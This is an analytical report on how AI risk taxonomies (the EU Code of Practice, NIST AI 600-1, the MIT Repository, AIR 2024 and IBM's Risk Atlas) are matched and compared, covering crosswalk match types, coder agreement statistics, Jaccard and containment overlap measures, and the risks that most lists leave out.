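Suppose a stranger asks a chatbot for a woman's home address and the chatbot provides it. The other six frameworks address this kind of leak, but Article 15(5) probably does not, because simply asking is hardly an attack. A developer that wanted its leak tests to count under the Act would have to include attacks among them. The article also applies only to high-risk AI systems, so the developer of an ordinary chatbot might have no duty under it.

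The "close" match to NIST is debatable. NIST's data privacy risk covers unauthorised use of personal data as well as leaks, so "broader" looks more accurate. Galdon Clavell and colleagues did choose "broader" when they matched their discrimination entry to NIST's wider risk of harmful bias.

The matches also go out of date. Eticas made these for version 2.0.0 of its taxonomy. In version 3.0.0 it renamed the entry and widened it to include confidential business information, and the old identifier now redirects to the new entry. The match to IBM's entry, which covers only personal information, should therefore change from exact to narrower. Anyone who followed the old identifier without checking the version would miss that the match is no longer exact.

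### A hard case: harmful manipulation

The EU Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. NIST's nearest entry is information integrity, which covers misleading content becoming easier to produce. MIT's taxonomy has no single equivalent. The matching below is original to this report, and nobody at the AI Office, NIST or MIT has reviewed it.

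Three invented incidents show how far the EU and NIST entries overlap:

- A government agency runs 10,000 fake accounts that spread a false story about a candidate. This fits both entries.
- A chatbot mistakenly gives two million people the wrong polling date. NIST includes unintentional falsehoods, so this fits information integrity. Nobody planned it, so it isn't strategic and doesn't fit the Code's entry.
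- A lobbyist's chatbot learns that a finance minister dreads embarrassment and plays on that fear for weeks, using only accurate statements. This fits harmful manipulation, but probably not information integrity, because none of the content is misleading.

Each entry covers cases that the other does not, so neither "broader" nor "narrower" works. "Close" would encourage a developer to reuse its evidence, and a test of how often a model gets polling dates wrong reveals nothing about how well it manipulates ministers. The best choice is "related". The same reasoning gives these results for MIT:

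| MIT subdomain | Overlap with harmful manipulation | Main difference | Match type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | Propaganda campaigns | Also covers surveillance and censorship, but not pressure on one minister | Related |
| Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | Pressure on one minister | Also covers ordinary fraud, but not mass campaigns | Related |
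| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | A model's ability to persuade | Also covers many other abilities | Related |
| False or misleading information | None, if the falsehood is unintentional | Has no element of strategy | No relationship |

A developer with good evidence about harmful manipulation would therefore have partial evidence for three MIT subdomains and complete evidence for none.

Even if entry A matches entry B and B matches entry C, A may not match C. Harmful manipulation is related to information integrity, which is related to MIT's "False or misleading information" because both cover a model's unintended errors. A program that followed those two links would connect manipulation to unintended errors. Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn that the way A supports B may differ from the way B supports C.

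### Why matches fail

Many bad matches pair two different kinds of thing, often a harm and a control. Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoid an exact match between discrimination and ISO/IEC 42001's control on impact assessments, because "a harm and an activity are not the same kind of thing". But their crosswalk for personal data lists a leak as an exact match for AIUC-1's control for preventing leaks. A company could have evidence for that control, showing that its filter is installed and running, while the model still reveals addresses when a user asks in Portuguese. "Related" would therefore be a safer label than "exact".

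Matching a capability to a harm causes a different problem, because capability tests give better evidence against the harm than for it. If testers try hard and find that a model can't write persuasive propaganda, that is good evidence against harm by that route, but if it can, the harm still depends on who uses the model and what safeguards are in place.

Serious harm can also follow from a fairly ordinary error. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the severity to the school's procedure, which had no human check before the armed response. The detector's error rate would not have revealed that this check was missing.

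The third error is to match a legal duty to a voluntary action. Dhiman argues that crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU AI Act hide three differences that better wording cannot remove:

- Legal status. The Act is binding, NIST's framework is voluntary, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard with certificates.
- What each one governs. The Act governs AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, NIST's framework governs the work of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's management system.
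- The idea of risk. The Act largely assigns risk levels in advance from a list of uses, while NIST's framework has organisations measure risk in context.

Dhiman applies this to a bank that uses AI for credit scoring. The bank can use the same bias tests and decision logs for its ISO certificate, its internal risk management and its legal duties. But the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, so the bank has to meet the high-risk rules even if its own measurements show little risk. Dhiman would record all three verdicts side by side and never average them.

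Dhiman's alternative to a crosswalk is a single register that links each control to every clause it serves and to the evidence. A clause may need several controls. This is a sensible design, and much closer to the FAA's compliance table than a plain crosswalk is. But he has not yet tested it in a real organisation, and he accepts that it needs regular re-mapping as the three documents change.

### Matching by hand and by machine

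IBM has built the most developed public tools for matching entries across lists. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxonomy that sorts risks by where they originate, with categories for a model's input, its inference (the stage when it produces an answer), its output, and non-technical matters. Each entry has a description, a reason for concern and, where possible, a real example. Some also list related risks from other taxonomies. The entry for hallucination lists NIST's confabulation and overreliance, which comes from a list by the security group OWASP. "Related" is a fair label for overreliance, which is something users do, but rather weak for confabulation, which is nearly a synonym for hallucination.

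The same team released an open-source toolkit called Risk Atlas Nexus, which IBM now calls AI Atlas Nexus. It stores taxonomies as a network of linked entries. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a version with nine taxonomies, including those from MIT and NIST. A user describes a planned product, such as a medical chatbot that assesses symptoms, and a language model proposes relevant risks for the user to review. Selecting "Confabulation" then brings up NIST's definition, similar risks in other lists, possible controls and relevant benchmarks.

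The toolkit stores its matches in the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM), a plain table with a block of general information at the top. A sample row in IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* links "Violent Crimes" to "Harmful output" as a related match, with fields for the author, the date, a comment, and whether a person made the match by hand.

The sample rows have no separate field for the version of either list. Some identifiers, such as the one for OWASP's list, include a version number, but the MIT Repository's does not. A match to MIT's subdomain 4.2 could therefore refer to cyberattacks or fraud, depending on the date of the match.

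IBM's guide describes matching by hand and two automatic methods, which it labels experimental. One method converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that software can find texts with similar meanings. The other asks a language model whether two risks might be related. IBM treats the results as proposals, with "essential human verification" as the next step. This check matters because similar wording can describe different kinds of things. Embeddings would probably place "PII leakage" very close to "Prevent PII leakage", although the first is a harm and the second is a control.

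People still do most of the matching elsewhere. Eticas auditors review their matches by hand, one category at a time, though the company is considering partial automation. Many lists are also not machine-readable. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* that most taxonomies exist only as text in research papers. Eticas and IBM publish theirs in machine-readable formats, but MIT publishes a spreadsheet, which Golpayegani and colleagues do not count as machine-readable.

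Many published crosswalks come from organisations with an interest in the result. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists one from Microsoft that links NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001, and one from Singapore that links AI 600-1 to the country's own testing framework. NIST checks that each crosswalk describes its framework accurately. It also warns that listing a crosswalk is not an endorsement and doesn't imply that either of the linked documents fully covers the other.

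### Would two people make the same match?

A crosswalk is useful only if a second competent person would produce roughly the same one. The simplest measure is how often two people match entries the same way, but this can mislead because they sometimes agree by chance.

Suppose two assessors each read 100 incident reports and decide whether each one is a case of harmful manipulation. Each says yes to 20 reports:

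| | Second assessor: yes | Second assessor: no |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: yes | 10 | 10 |
| First assessor: no | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 reports out of 100, which sounds good. But if both had said yes to 20 reports at random, they would have agreed on a yes 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and on a no 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the assessors achieved:

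kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.375 is poor. If the second assessor had said no to every report, the two would still have agreed on 80 reports, but kappa would have been 0. This matters for risk lists because many categories are rare, and assessors can easily agree that most reports don't belong in a rare category.

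Jiao and colleagues measured agreement on a random sample of 150 from 1,331 reported incidents involving children and AI. Two coders independently classified each sampled incident by type of harm and by the failure behind it. They also flagged cases where the reports suggested a plausible worst-case harm but didn't confirm it. For the types of harm and failure, the team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

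*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tests a security-incident taxonomy that lets coders apply many tags to one incident. It compares two coders' tags using the Jaccard index, the number of tags both applied divided by the number at least one applied. If each coder applied ten tags and eight were the same, the index would be 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67.

| Study | What the coders decided | Sample | Agreement |
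|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | 150 incidents, 2 coders | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of failure | 150 incidents, 2 coders | Alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Worst-case flag, yes or no | 150 incidents, 2 coders | Kappa 0.58 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Tags for a security incident | 5 incidents, 3 coders | Jaccard 0.65 to 0.78, mean 0.71 |

The Jaccard figures are not comparable with the others because they include agreement by chance. Five incidents are also too few to support strong conclusions. By the usual convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about types of failure as provisional.

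Jiao and colleagues report how many incidents fell into each category of harm to individual children, so we can estimate what an alpha of 0.73 means in practice. Chance alone would produce about 29% agreement on those categories. If the alpha applies to them, the coders agreed on about 81% of incidents, and a second person would have filed about one in five under a different heading. For example, the team filed the Baltimore case under autonomy, as a loss of rights and freedoms, because the student had no injury, but someone else might reasonably have chosen psychological harm.

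Jiao and colleagues' coders had most trouble separating malicious use from improper use, and breaches of social norms from breaches of governance rules. In Bieringer and colleagues' test, the coders disagreed most over types of harm, an area in which two of them had much less background than the third. The same study also had ChatGPT tag incidents, and its agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55. Newer models would probably do better, but this would need to be measured.

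These figures probably overstate how consistently the taxonomies can be applied, because in both studies the coders belonged to the team that wrote the scheme. An outside auditor with only the published definitions would probably agree with those coders less often.

Both studies measured how people classify incidents. Matching two definitions is a different task, which could be easier or harder. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give no agreement figure for their crosswalk, and the MIT Repository can't have one for its categories as long as a single person classifies each risk. Eticas's 32 subcategories and NIST's 12 risks make 384 pairs. Two auditors could judge them separately in a few days, and the resulting kappa would help a developer decide how far to rely on a match.

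## Measuring how far the lists overlap

A developer can use a crosswalk to find tests that serve two lists, but its table of pairs doesn't measure how much the lists overlap overall. To measure that, an assessor can sort both lists into a common scheme and count the categories they share. The MIT taxonomy is the most convenient scheme, because Slattery and colleagues have already sorted 65 documents, including NIST AI 600-1, into its 24 subdomains. The subdomain numbers below follow their 2025 preprint, not the project's website.

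### Coverage sets, the Jaccard index and containment

A list's coverage set is the group of categories in the common scheme that the list mentions at least once. Two measures compare the coverage sets of list A and list B:

- Jaccard index = categories that both lists cover ÷ categories that at least one of them covers
- Containment of A in B = categories that both lists cover ÷ categories that A covers

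Suppose a hospital's list covers only privacy and bias, and its regulator's list covers those two and eight others. The Jaccard index is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.20, which looks like serious disagreement even though the regulator's list has everything the hospital's has. The containment of the hospital's list in the regulator's is 2 ÷ 2, or 1. Containment in the other direction is 0.20, so anyone who quotes a containment figure has to give the direction.

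Both measures give a passing mention the same weight as a detailed chapter. They also don't account for how serious each risk is, so a shared entry on spam counts as much as one on nerve gas.

### How much of the scheme one document covers

None of the 65 documents in the 2025 preprint covers all 24 subdomains. The average is eight, or a third.

The preprint is inconsistent about which document covers the most subdomains. In its summary, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) cover 19, or "70%", but 19 out of 24 is 79%. In the full table, Gabriel and colleagues cover 16 and Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) cover 19. The summary probably contains part of an older sentence, since 16 out of the 23 subdomains in the Repository's first version is 70%.

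The total of 19 for Gipiškis and colleagues looks one too low, because their row has 20 marks. The printed totals seem to leave out the newest subdomain, multi-agent risks, since another document has its only mark in that column and a printed total of zero. The 2026 journal article by Slattery and colleagues, which covers 74 documents, gives a range of 1 to 20 and the same average of eight.

### NIST AI 600-1 and AIR 2024

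In the preprint's table, NIST covers 10 subdomains and *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which presents a taxonomy drawn from government and company policies, covers 11. NIST has 12 entries and AIR 2024 has 314, so the number of entries is a poor guide to coverage.

| Covered by | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Both | Unfair discrimination (1.1), toxic content (1.2), privacy (2.1), disinformation and surveillance (4.1), cyberattacks and weapons (4.2), overreliance (5.1) |
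| NIST only | False information (3.1), devaluation of human effort (6.3), environmental harm (6.6), lack of transparency (7.4) |
| AIR 2024 only | Attacks on AI systems (2.2), fraud and targeted manipulation (4.3), loss of human agency (5.2), inequality and job quality (6.2), competitive dynamics (6.4) |

The NIST and AIR 2024 lists share 6 of the 15 subdomains that either one covers, so their Jaccard index is 0.40. AIR 2024 covers 6 of the 10 subdomains that NIST covers, a containment of 0.60, and NIST covers 6 of the 11 that AIR 2024 covers, a containment of 0.55.

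Whether 0.40 is high depends partly on how much overlap chance alone would produce, as it did with the two assessors and their incident reports. Two lists of 10 and 11 subdomains drawn at random would share 4.6 on average, and would share six or more about 22% of the time, so the six shared here are not much better than chance. Random draws treat all subdomains as equally likely, but some are far more popular than others. Allowing for popularity would make the agreement look weaker still, because four of the six shared subdomains are among the five that more than half of all the documents mention.

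The score also depends on how the MIT coders classified a few entries. They normally put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, so an entry that covers two subjects may count for only one. NIST's information security risk includes both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems, but the table doesn't mark NIST as covering 2.2. NIST's bias risk includes worse performance for some groups, which is subdomain 1.3, but the table doesn't mark that either. AIR 2024 has an intellectual property category, which seems to cover the same subject that probably led the coders to mark NIST for 6.3.

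| Coding | Shared | Covered by either | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6 | 15 | 0.40 |
| Credit NIST with attacks on AI systems (2.2) | 7 | 15 | 0.47 |
| Credit NIST with unequal performance (1.3) | 6 | 16 | 0.38 |
| Credit AIR 2024 with devaluation of human effort (6.3) | 7 | 15 | 0.47 |
| Make all three changes | 8 | 16 | 0.50 |

Each change is defensible, and the lists are the same in every row, so a difference of 0.1 between two Jaccard scores under this scheme is probably not worth interpreting.

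Granularity affects the index even more. With the seven MIT domains instead of the 24 subdomains, NIST covers all seven and AIR 2024 covers five, for an index of 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. Any list covering five domains would score the same against NIST, so we can learn almost nothing about AIR 2024 in particular from this apparently strong agreement.

Rating how well a document covers each subdomain would improve on recording only whether the document mentions it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used a language model to do this for about 1,000 governance documents, most of them American. It warns that the model tends to overstate coverage when a document contains governance language, and that the scores show broad patterns and are not precise measurements.

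### Placing the EU's four risks in the scheme

The MIT team did not code the EU Code of Practice in the preprint's table, so the coding below is original. Nobody at MIT or the AI Office has reviewed it. It uses the definitions in the Code's appendix, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, and an entry can count for more than one subdomain.

| Specified risk | MIT subdomains | Reason |
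|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 4.2 | Covers weapons and mass harm |
| Cyber offence | 4.2 | Covers cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | 7.1, 7.2 | The definition includes both power-seeking and self-replication |
| Harmful manipulation | 4.1, 4.3, 7.2 | The definition includes mass influence, pressure on individual decision-makers and persuasive ability |

The EU's coverage set therefore has five subdomains. Two of the four risks fall into subdomain 4.2, which would make it a poor heading for an EU compliance file, because a developer could fill it with evidence about malware and include nothing about pathogens.

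| Compared with | Subdomains it covers | Shared with the EU's five | Jaccard index | Containment of the EU list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1 | 10 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| AIR 2024 | 11 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

AIR 2024 and Gipiškis et al. have similar Jaccard scores against the EU list, but Gipiškis et al. cover all five of its subdomains, while AIR 2024 doesn't cover loss of control. The index doesn't reflect this difference because a set of five can score at most 0.25 (5 ÷ 20) against a set of 20. The EU list is deliberately short, so the index mostly measures the difference in length.

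Containment is also more useful to a developer than a Jaccard index of 0.15. A company that has organised its evidence by NIST's list and then signs the Code already has headings for two of the five subdomains and must add the other three.

Containment can change sharply when the sets are small. If each EU risk were assigned to only one subdomain, as in MIT's usual procedure, the EU set would shrink to 4.1, 4.2 and 7.1. Its containment in NIST would then rise from 0.40 to 0.67, although NIST would still not cover loss of control. It is safer to name the missing subdomains than to quote the figure alone.

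The result also depends on which part of the Code counts as the list. When providers look for other systemic risks, they must draw on a longer set of examples, which includes discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentration of power, and hateful or false content. Counting the clearest of these examples would add six subdomains (1.1, 1.2, 2.1, 3.1, 6.1 and 6.6). The EU set would then have 11 subdomains and share seven with NIST, and the Jaccard index would rise from 0.15 to 0.50. Both sets are defensible, so someone could honestly use this comparison to argue either that the EU and the US agree or that they don't. The shorter set is better for compliance evidence, because a provider may examine the other examples and decide that none is a systemic risk.

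### How AIR 2024 compares companies and governments

Researchers from Virtue AI, Virginia Tech, Stanford and other institutions built AIR 2024 from 24 documents, eight from governments and 16 from companies. The government documents are the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and five Chinese regulations and standards. The company documents are mostly acceptable-use policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model. They come from nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Cohere, Mistral, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Baidu.

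AIR 2024 leaves out safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in order to keep to prohibitions that can be compared directly with binding law. This probably explains why it has nothing in MIT's domain on AI system safety. A customer policy governs what customers do, such as writing malware, so a company can't sensibly use one to forbid a model to resist shutdown.

The researchers read every line by hand, without language models, to avoid invented risks. For example, OpenAI's policy forbade tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models also named accounting and government services, so those two became separate entries. The researchers then grouped the specific risks into broader ones. All of these kinds of advice belong to "advice in heavily regulated industries", which is part of "operational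 misuses" within "system and operational risks".

The finished taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories:

| Top-level group | Third-level categories | Lowest-level entries |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 8 | 145 |

The last group is so large because the team combined each way of violating privacy with each type of sensitive data, producing 72 entries, and each discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, producing 60. These 132 combinations make up 42% of the taxonomy. They can usefully remind testers to cover health records as well as home addresses, but they aren't 132 separate kinds of danger. Galdon Clavell and colleagues credit AIR 2024 with making risks traceable to compliance language, but say that its 314 types make classification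 burdensome and that wording taken from policies needs more work before it can serve as a test design.

For the comparison, the team grouped the 16 company documents into 13 sets. Only four of the 45 third-level categories appear in all 13:

- unauthorised privacy violations
- types of sensitive data
- harassment
- other unlawful or criminal activities

Three more, namely celebrating suffering, monetised sexual content and child sexual abuse, appear in all but one.

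The lists agree less at the lowest level. The harassment category has 11 entries, such as bullying, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company names more than six of them. Cohere and DeepSeek each name six, so they could share as few as one. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* warns that policies that match on broad categories may differ on specific risks, and argues that taxonomies with fewer than 50 categories would benefit from more detail.

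Some categories are nearly unique to one company or country. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically addressed non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI's updated policy addressed deterring people from voting. Offensive language, disrupting social order, unfair market practices and fraudulent schemes appeared only in the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu, the two Chinese companies. Covering more categories is not always better. The researchers say China's pressure on companies to prevent some of these things, such as "subverting state power", amounts to censorship.

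The government documents cover fewer categories than the company policies combined. The EU's two laws mention 23 of the 45 categories, but the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only seven. China's five documents also mention 23. The US order covers 16 according to the paper's text and 20 according to a caption. The text also gives the number of categories shared by all three jurisdictions as seven but lists ten, including automated decision-making, privacy violations and discriminatory activities. If ten is right, the shared categories make up 43% of the EU's 23.

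The paper reports containment without using the term. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover 20 of the categories, and the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu each include more than 90% of those 20. This is unsurprising, since the measures bind both companies. The gaps are in the unsafe autonomous operation of systems and in advice in regulated industries, where both companies instead make users responsible for the risks.

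The researchers conclude that governments could add requirements without much extra burden on some companies, whose policies already go further than the law. That is true of rules about what customers may do, but it would be much less true of a duty to prove that a model is safe in each category. Writing "no harassment" into a policy takes almost no work, while testing a model for harassment in 30 languages takes a lot.

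These figures describe mid-2024, before the EU had drafted its Code of Practice and before the AI Act took effect. President Trump revoked the US executive order in January 2025, so the American column no longer describes current policy. The order was also the only one of the 24 documents to name the disempowerment of workers. Companies often rewrite their policies too. OpenAI's 2024 policy had already dropped its 2023 categories for depicting violence and for military uses. The method is still a good model, but an assessor would have to repeat the exercise to find out what companies and governments share today.

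### The EU list and the developers' lists

The Code specifies only four risks, so the Code itself can serve as the scheme for comparing developers' safety frameworks. Covering these four has become a common expectation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these documents, expects a framework for a chatbot model to cover cybersecurity, CBRN, manipulation, and loss of control including autonomous AI research, which are the EU's four under slightly different names. A framework that omits one can still get a good grade if the company justifies the omission, but overlap scores don't distinguish justified omissions from unjustified ones.

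AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents the four default risks as an advance on existing practice because the Code requires companies to consider specific types of risk. Comparing the list with developers' own thresholds shows how large the advance is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for at least part of three of the four risks (CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control), and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has them for at least part of two (CBRN and loss of control). Neither has one for manipulation. The containment of the EU list is therefore 0.75 in OpenAI's framework and 0.50 in Anthropic's, and the Jaccard index between the two companies is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

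But "at least part" is a generous rule. Neither company has a threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, and OpenAI's thresholds cover only the self-improvement part of loss of control. If a threshold had to cover the EU's whole definition, OpenAI would match only on cyber offence and Anthropic, arguably, only on loss of control. Each would then cover a quarter of the EU list, and the index between the two companies would fall from 0.67 to 0.

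OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names all four EU risks, but OpenAI wrote it partly to comply with the Code, so this is not independent agreement with the EU's experts. The Code's drafters also took international approaches into account. Because one list may be copied from another, agreement among several lists is weaker evidence that they name the right risks than it first appears.

### Agreement on names, definitions and thresholds

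Two lists can use the same name for different risks, or different names for the same risk. "Privacy" might mean in one list that a model doesn't leak its training data, and in another that a government doesn't spy on its citizens. Slattery and colleagues compare these mismatches to what psychologists call "jingle jangle fallacies".

EU law has its own example. As Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), the Digital Services Act also requires companies to deal with "systemic risk". It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it has four categories:

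- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse and elections
- harm to minors and public well-being

Only the category on elections closely matches one of the Code's four risks, harmful manipulation. An assessor who matched the two laws by the phrase "systemic risk" would wrongly record perfect agreement. A company that runs a large social network and also develops an advanced model could have to assess both sets of risks.

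Definitions can also be too vague to compare. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) welcomes the Code's reference to harmful manipulation but finds the wording too vague to capture risks to elections and civic participation. It also objects that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under this heading, which isn't quite right, since democratic processes are among the examples that providers must draw on. The complaint about vagueness is fair, though, because assessors could classify the same behaviour differently. If a chatbot discouraged young people from voting with relentless gloom about politics, one assessor might call it "strategic distortion" and another might call it bad style.

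Biological weapons are a better case for agreement, because the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic all have an entry for them and describe roughly the same risk. But the Code covers accidents as well as attacks. If a model gave a careless laboratory the wrong instructions for storing a virus and the virus escaped, the Code's entry would apply, but neither company's threshold is about that kind of mistake. The thresholds also differ, since a model that made a known, regulated pathogen by itself would reach the higher threshold only at OpenAI, and the Code lets each provider set its own level.

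An assessor could therefore record separately whether two entries have the same name, whether their definitions cover the same cases, and whether the same test result would lead to the same decision. OpenAI's and Anthropic's entries for biological weapons match in name and mostly cover the same cases, but the same test result would not always lead to the same decision. Dhiman separates five layers when he compares whole frameworks: their legal purpose, whom or what they govern, how they reason about risk, their controls, and the evidence they call for. Five is probably too many for comparing individual entries, but a single overlap score would not show which layers differ.

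The companies and the AI Office are still working out how to identify scenarios for harmful manipulation. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Signatory Taskforce spent part of its third meeting on this. Until the signatories agree on scenarios, one of them could test its model's ability to write propaganda, another could test whether its model can persuade a minister to make a bad decision, and both could file the results under the same heading.

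## Finding the risks that lists leave out

A Jaccard index doesn't count risks that are missing from both lists, so two lists can score highly and still omit the same risks. An assessor can look for missing risks by comparing many lists to find risks that only a few mention, or by comparing a list with harms that have already happened.

### Risks that few lists mention

Slattery and colleagues counted how many of their 65 documents mention each of the 24 MIT subdomains. Discrimination appears in 63% and privacy leaks in 59%. AI welfare (the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient) appears in 3%, or about two documents, and multi-agent risks appear in 5%, or about three. The next rarest subdomain, pollution of the information ecosystem, appears in 16%.

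The newest figures are similar. In the 2026 version, AI welfare is still covered by 3% of the 74 frameworks, and coverage of multi-agent risks has risen to 7%, or about five frameworks, according to akesha's blog post *1,725 Ways AI Could Go Wrong*.

The number of documents that mention a risk is a better guide to what a typical list leaves out than the number of entries, and the two counts give different answers. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of all the risks in the 2025 database because a few documents describe them in detail. Competitive dynamics make up only 1%, although 21% of documents mention them.

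This method can only find a risk that somebody has already listed, and it can't show whether the other lists should have included it. Many lists may leave out AI welfare because their scope is harms to people.

### What laws and policies seldom cover

The MIT AI Risk Initiative worked with CSET on its language-model ratings of documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. The pilot covered more than 950 documents, and CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reported in April that the total had passed 1,000.

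The model scores each document's coverage of all 24 subdomains:

- 1 means that the document doesn't mention the risk.
- 2 means a brief mention with no specific measures.
- 3 means "good coverage", with clear measures, usually a paragraph or more.

The document has to address the risk itself. A law that sets up an oversight board doesn't count towards "governance failure" unless it describes how oversight might fail.

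The team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and, CSET reports, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six documents are a thin basis for scoring a thousand, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation is still under way. An older page of the Initiative's *AI Governance Map* includes a warning that the model misunderstood the "governance failure" subdomain, which made that subdomain's high ranking unreliable. It still ranks near the top of the current results.

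The low rankings are easier to believe than the high ones, because the model is known to overstate coverage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, power centralisation and environmental harm as the least covered risks. AI welfare and multi-agent risks are also the rarest in the academic lists.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to study 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The table shows some of its counts.

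| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |

Environmental harm appears in 38% of the lists that Slattery and colleagues collected but in under 6% of the federal documents. The subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals, which is close to the EU's "loss of control", is equally rare in the federal documents. A developer that took its risk list only from federal documents would have little reason to test for that risk.

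These counts probably overstate what the law requires, because they include proposals. Across the whole mapping, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that 43% of the documents it classed as binding law are enacted and 46% are defunct.

In other areas the counts understate legal coverage. Fewer than 30% of the documents on any risk domain mention finance, although experts in a separate MIT survey gave it a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks. AGORA typically leaves out general laws, many of which apply to banks, so Hung and colleagues treat the mismatch as a reason to investigate further.

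A smaller exercise, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It scored 21 governance instruments from 0 to 3 against 29 risks. The average score was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored close to zero.

### Comparing lists with harms that have occurred

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers write about with those that researchers write about and with reported harms. For developers, it uses model cards, the documents that accompany published models, with about 460,000 collected from the hosting site Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template unchanged.

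They had GPT-4o extract the risks from the rest and sort them into the seven MIT domains. GPT-4o also sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm. For researchers' views, they used an earlier version of the MIT Repository, with 967 risks and MIT's own labels.

| MIT domain | Model cards | MIT Repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system safety | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
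| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The biggest difference is in malicious use, which accounts for 22% of incidents but 4% of the risks in model cards. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from Canadian immigrants. The nearest warning that Rao and colleagues found in a model card was that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces", which would not have helped anyone prevent the scam.

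Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers neglect malicious use too, but the evidence is weaker. The gap is only five percentage points, and part of it may come from the labelling. When they tested GPT-4o on the Repository, it classified 32 of the 967 risks (about 3%) as malicious use when MIT's coders had put them in other categories. Such differences in labelling could explain up to three of the five points.

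The shares also measure emphasis, whereas a list needs to mention fraud only once to cover it. MIT's taxonomy covers it in a subdomain. The finding is more troubling for the shorter lists. The EU Code's four specified risks do not include ordinary fraud, although a scam on a large enough scale might count as harmful manipulation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for ordinary fraud.

### The OWASP Top 10 against 6,639 incidents

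Some lists also rank their entries. The security group OWASP publishes a Top 10 of risks for applications built on language models, and organisations use it to decide which risks to control or test for. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who help run the project, checked the experts' ranking against incidents.

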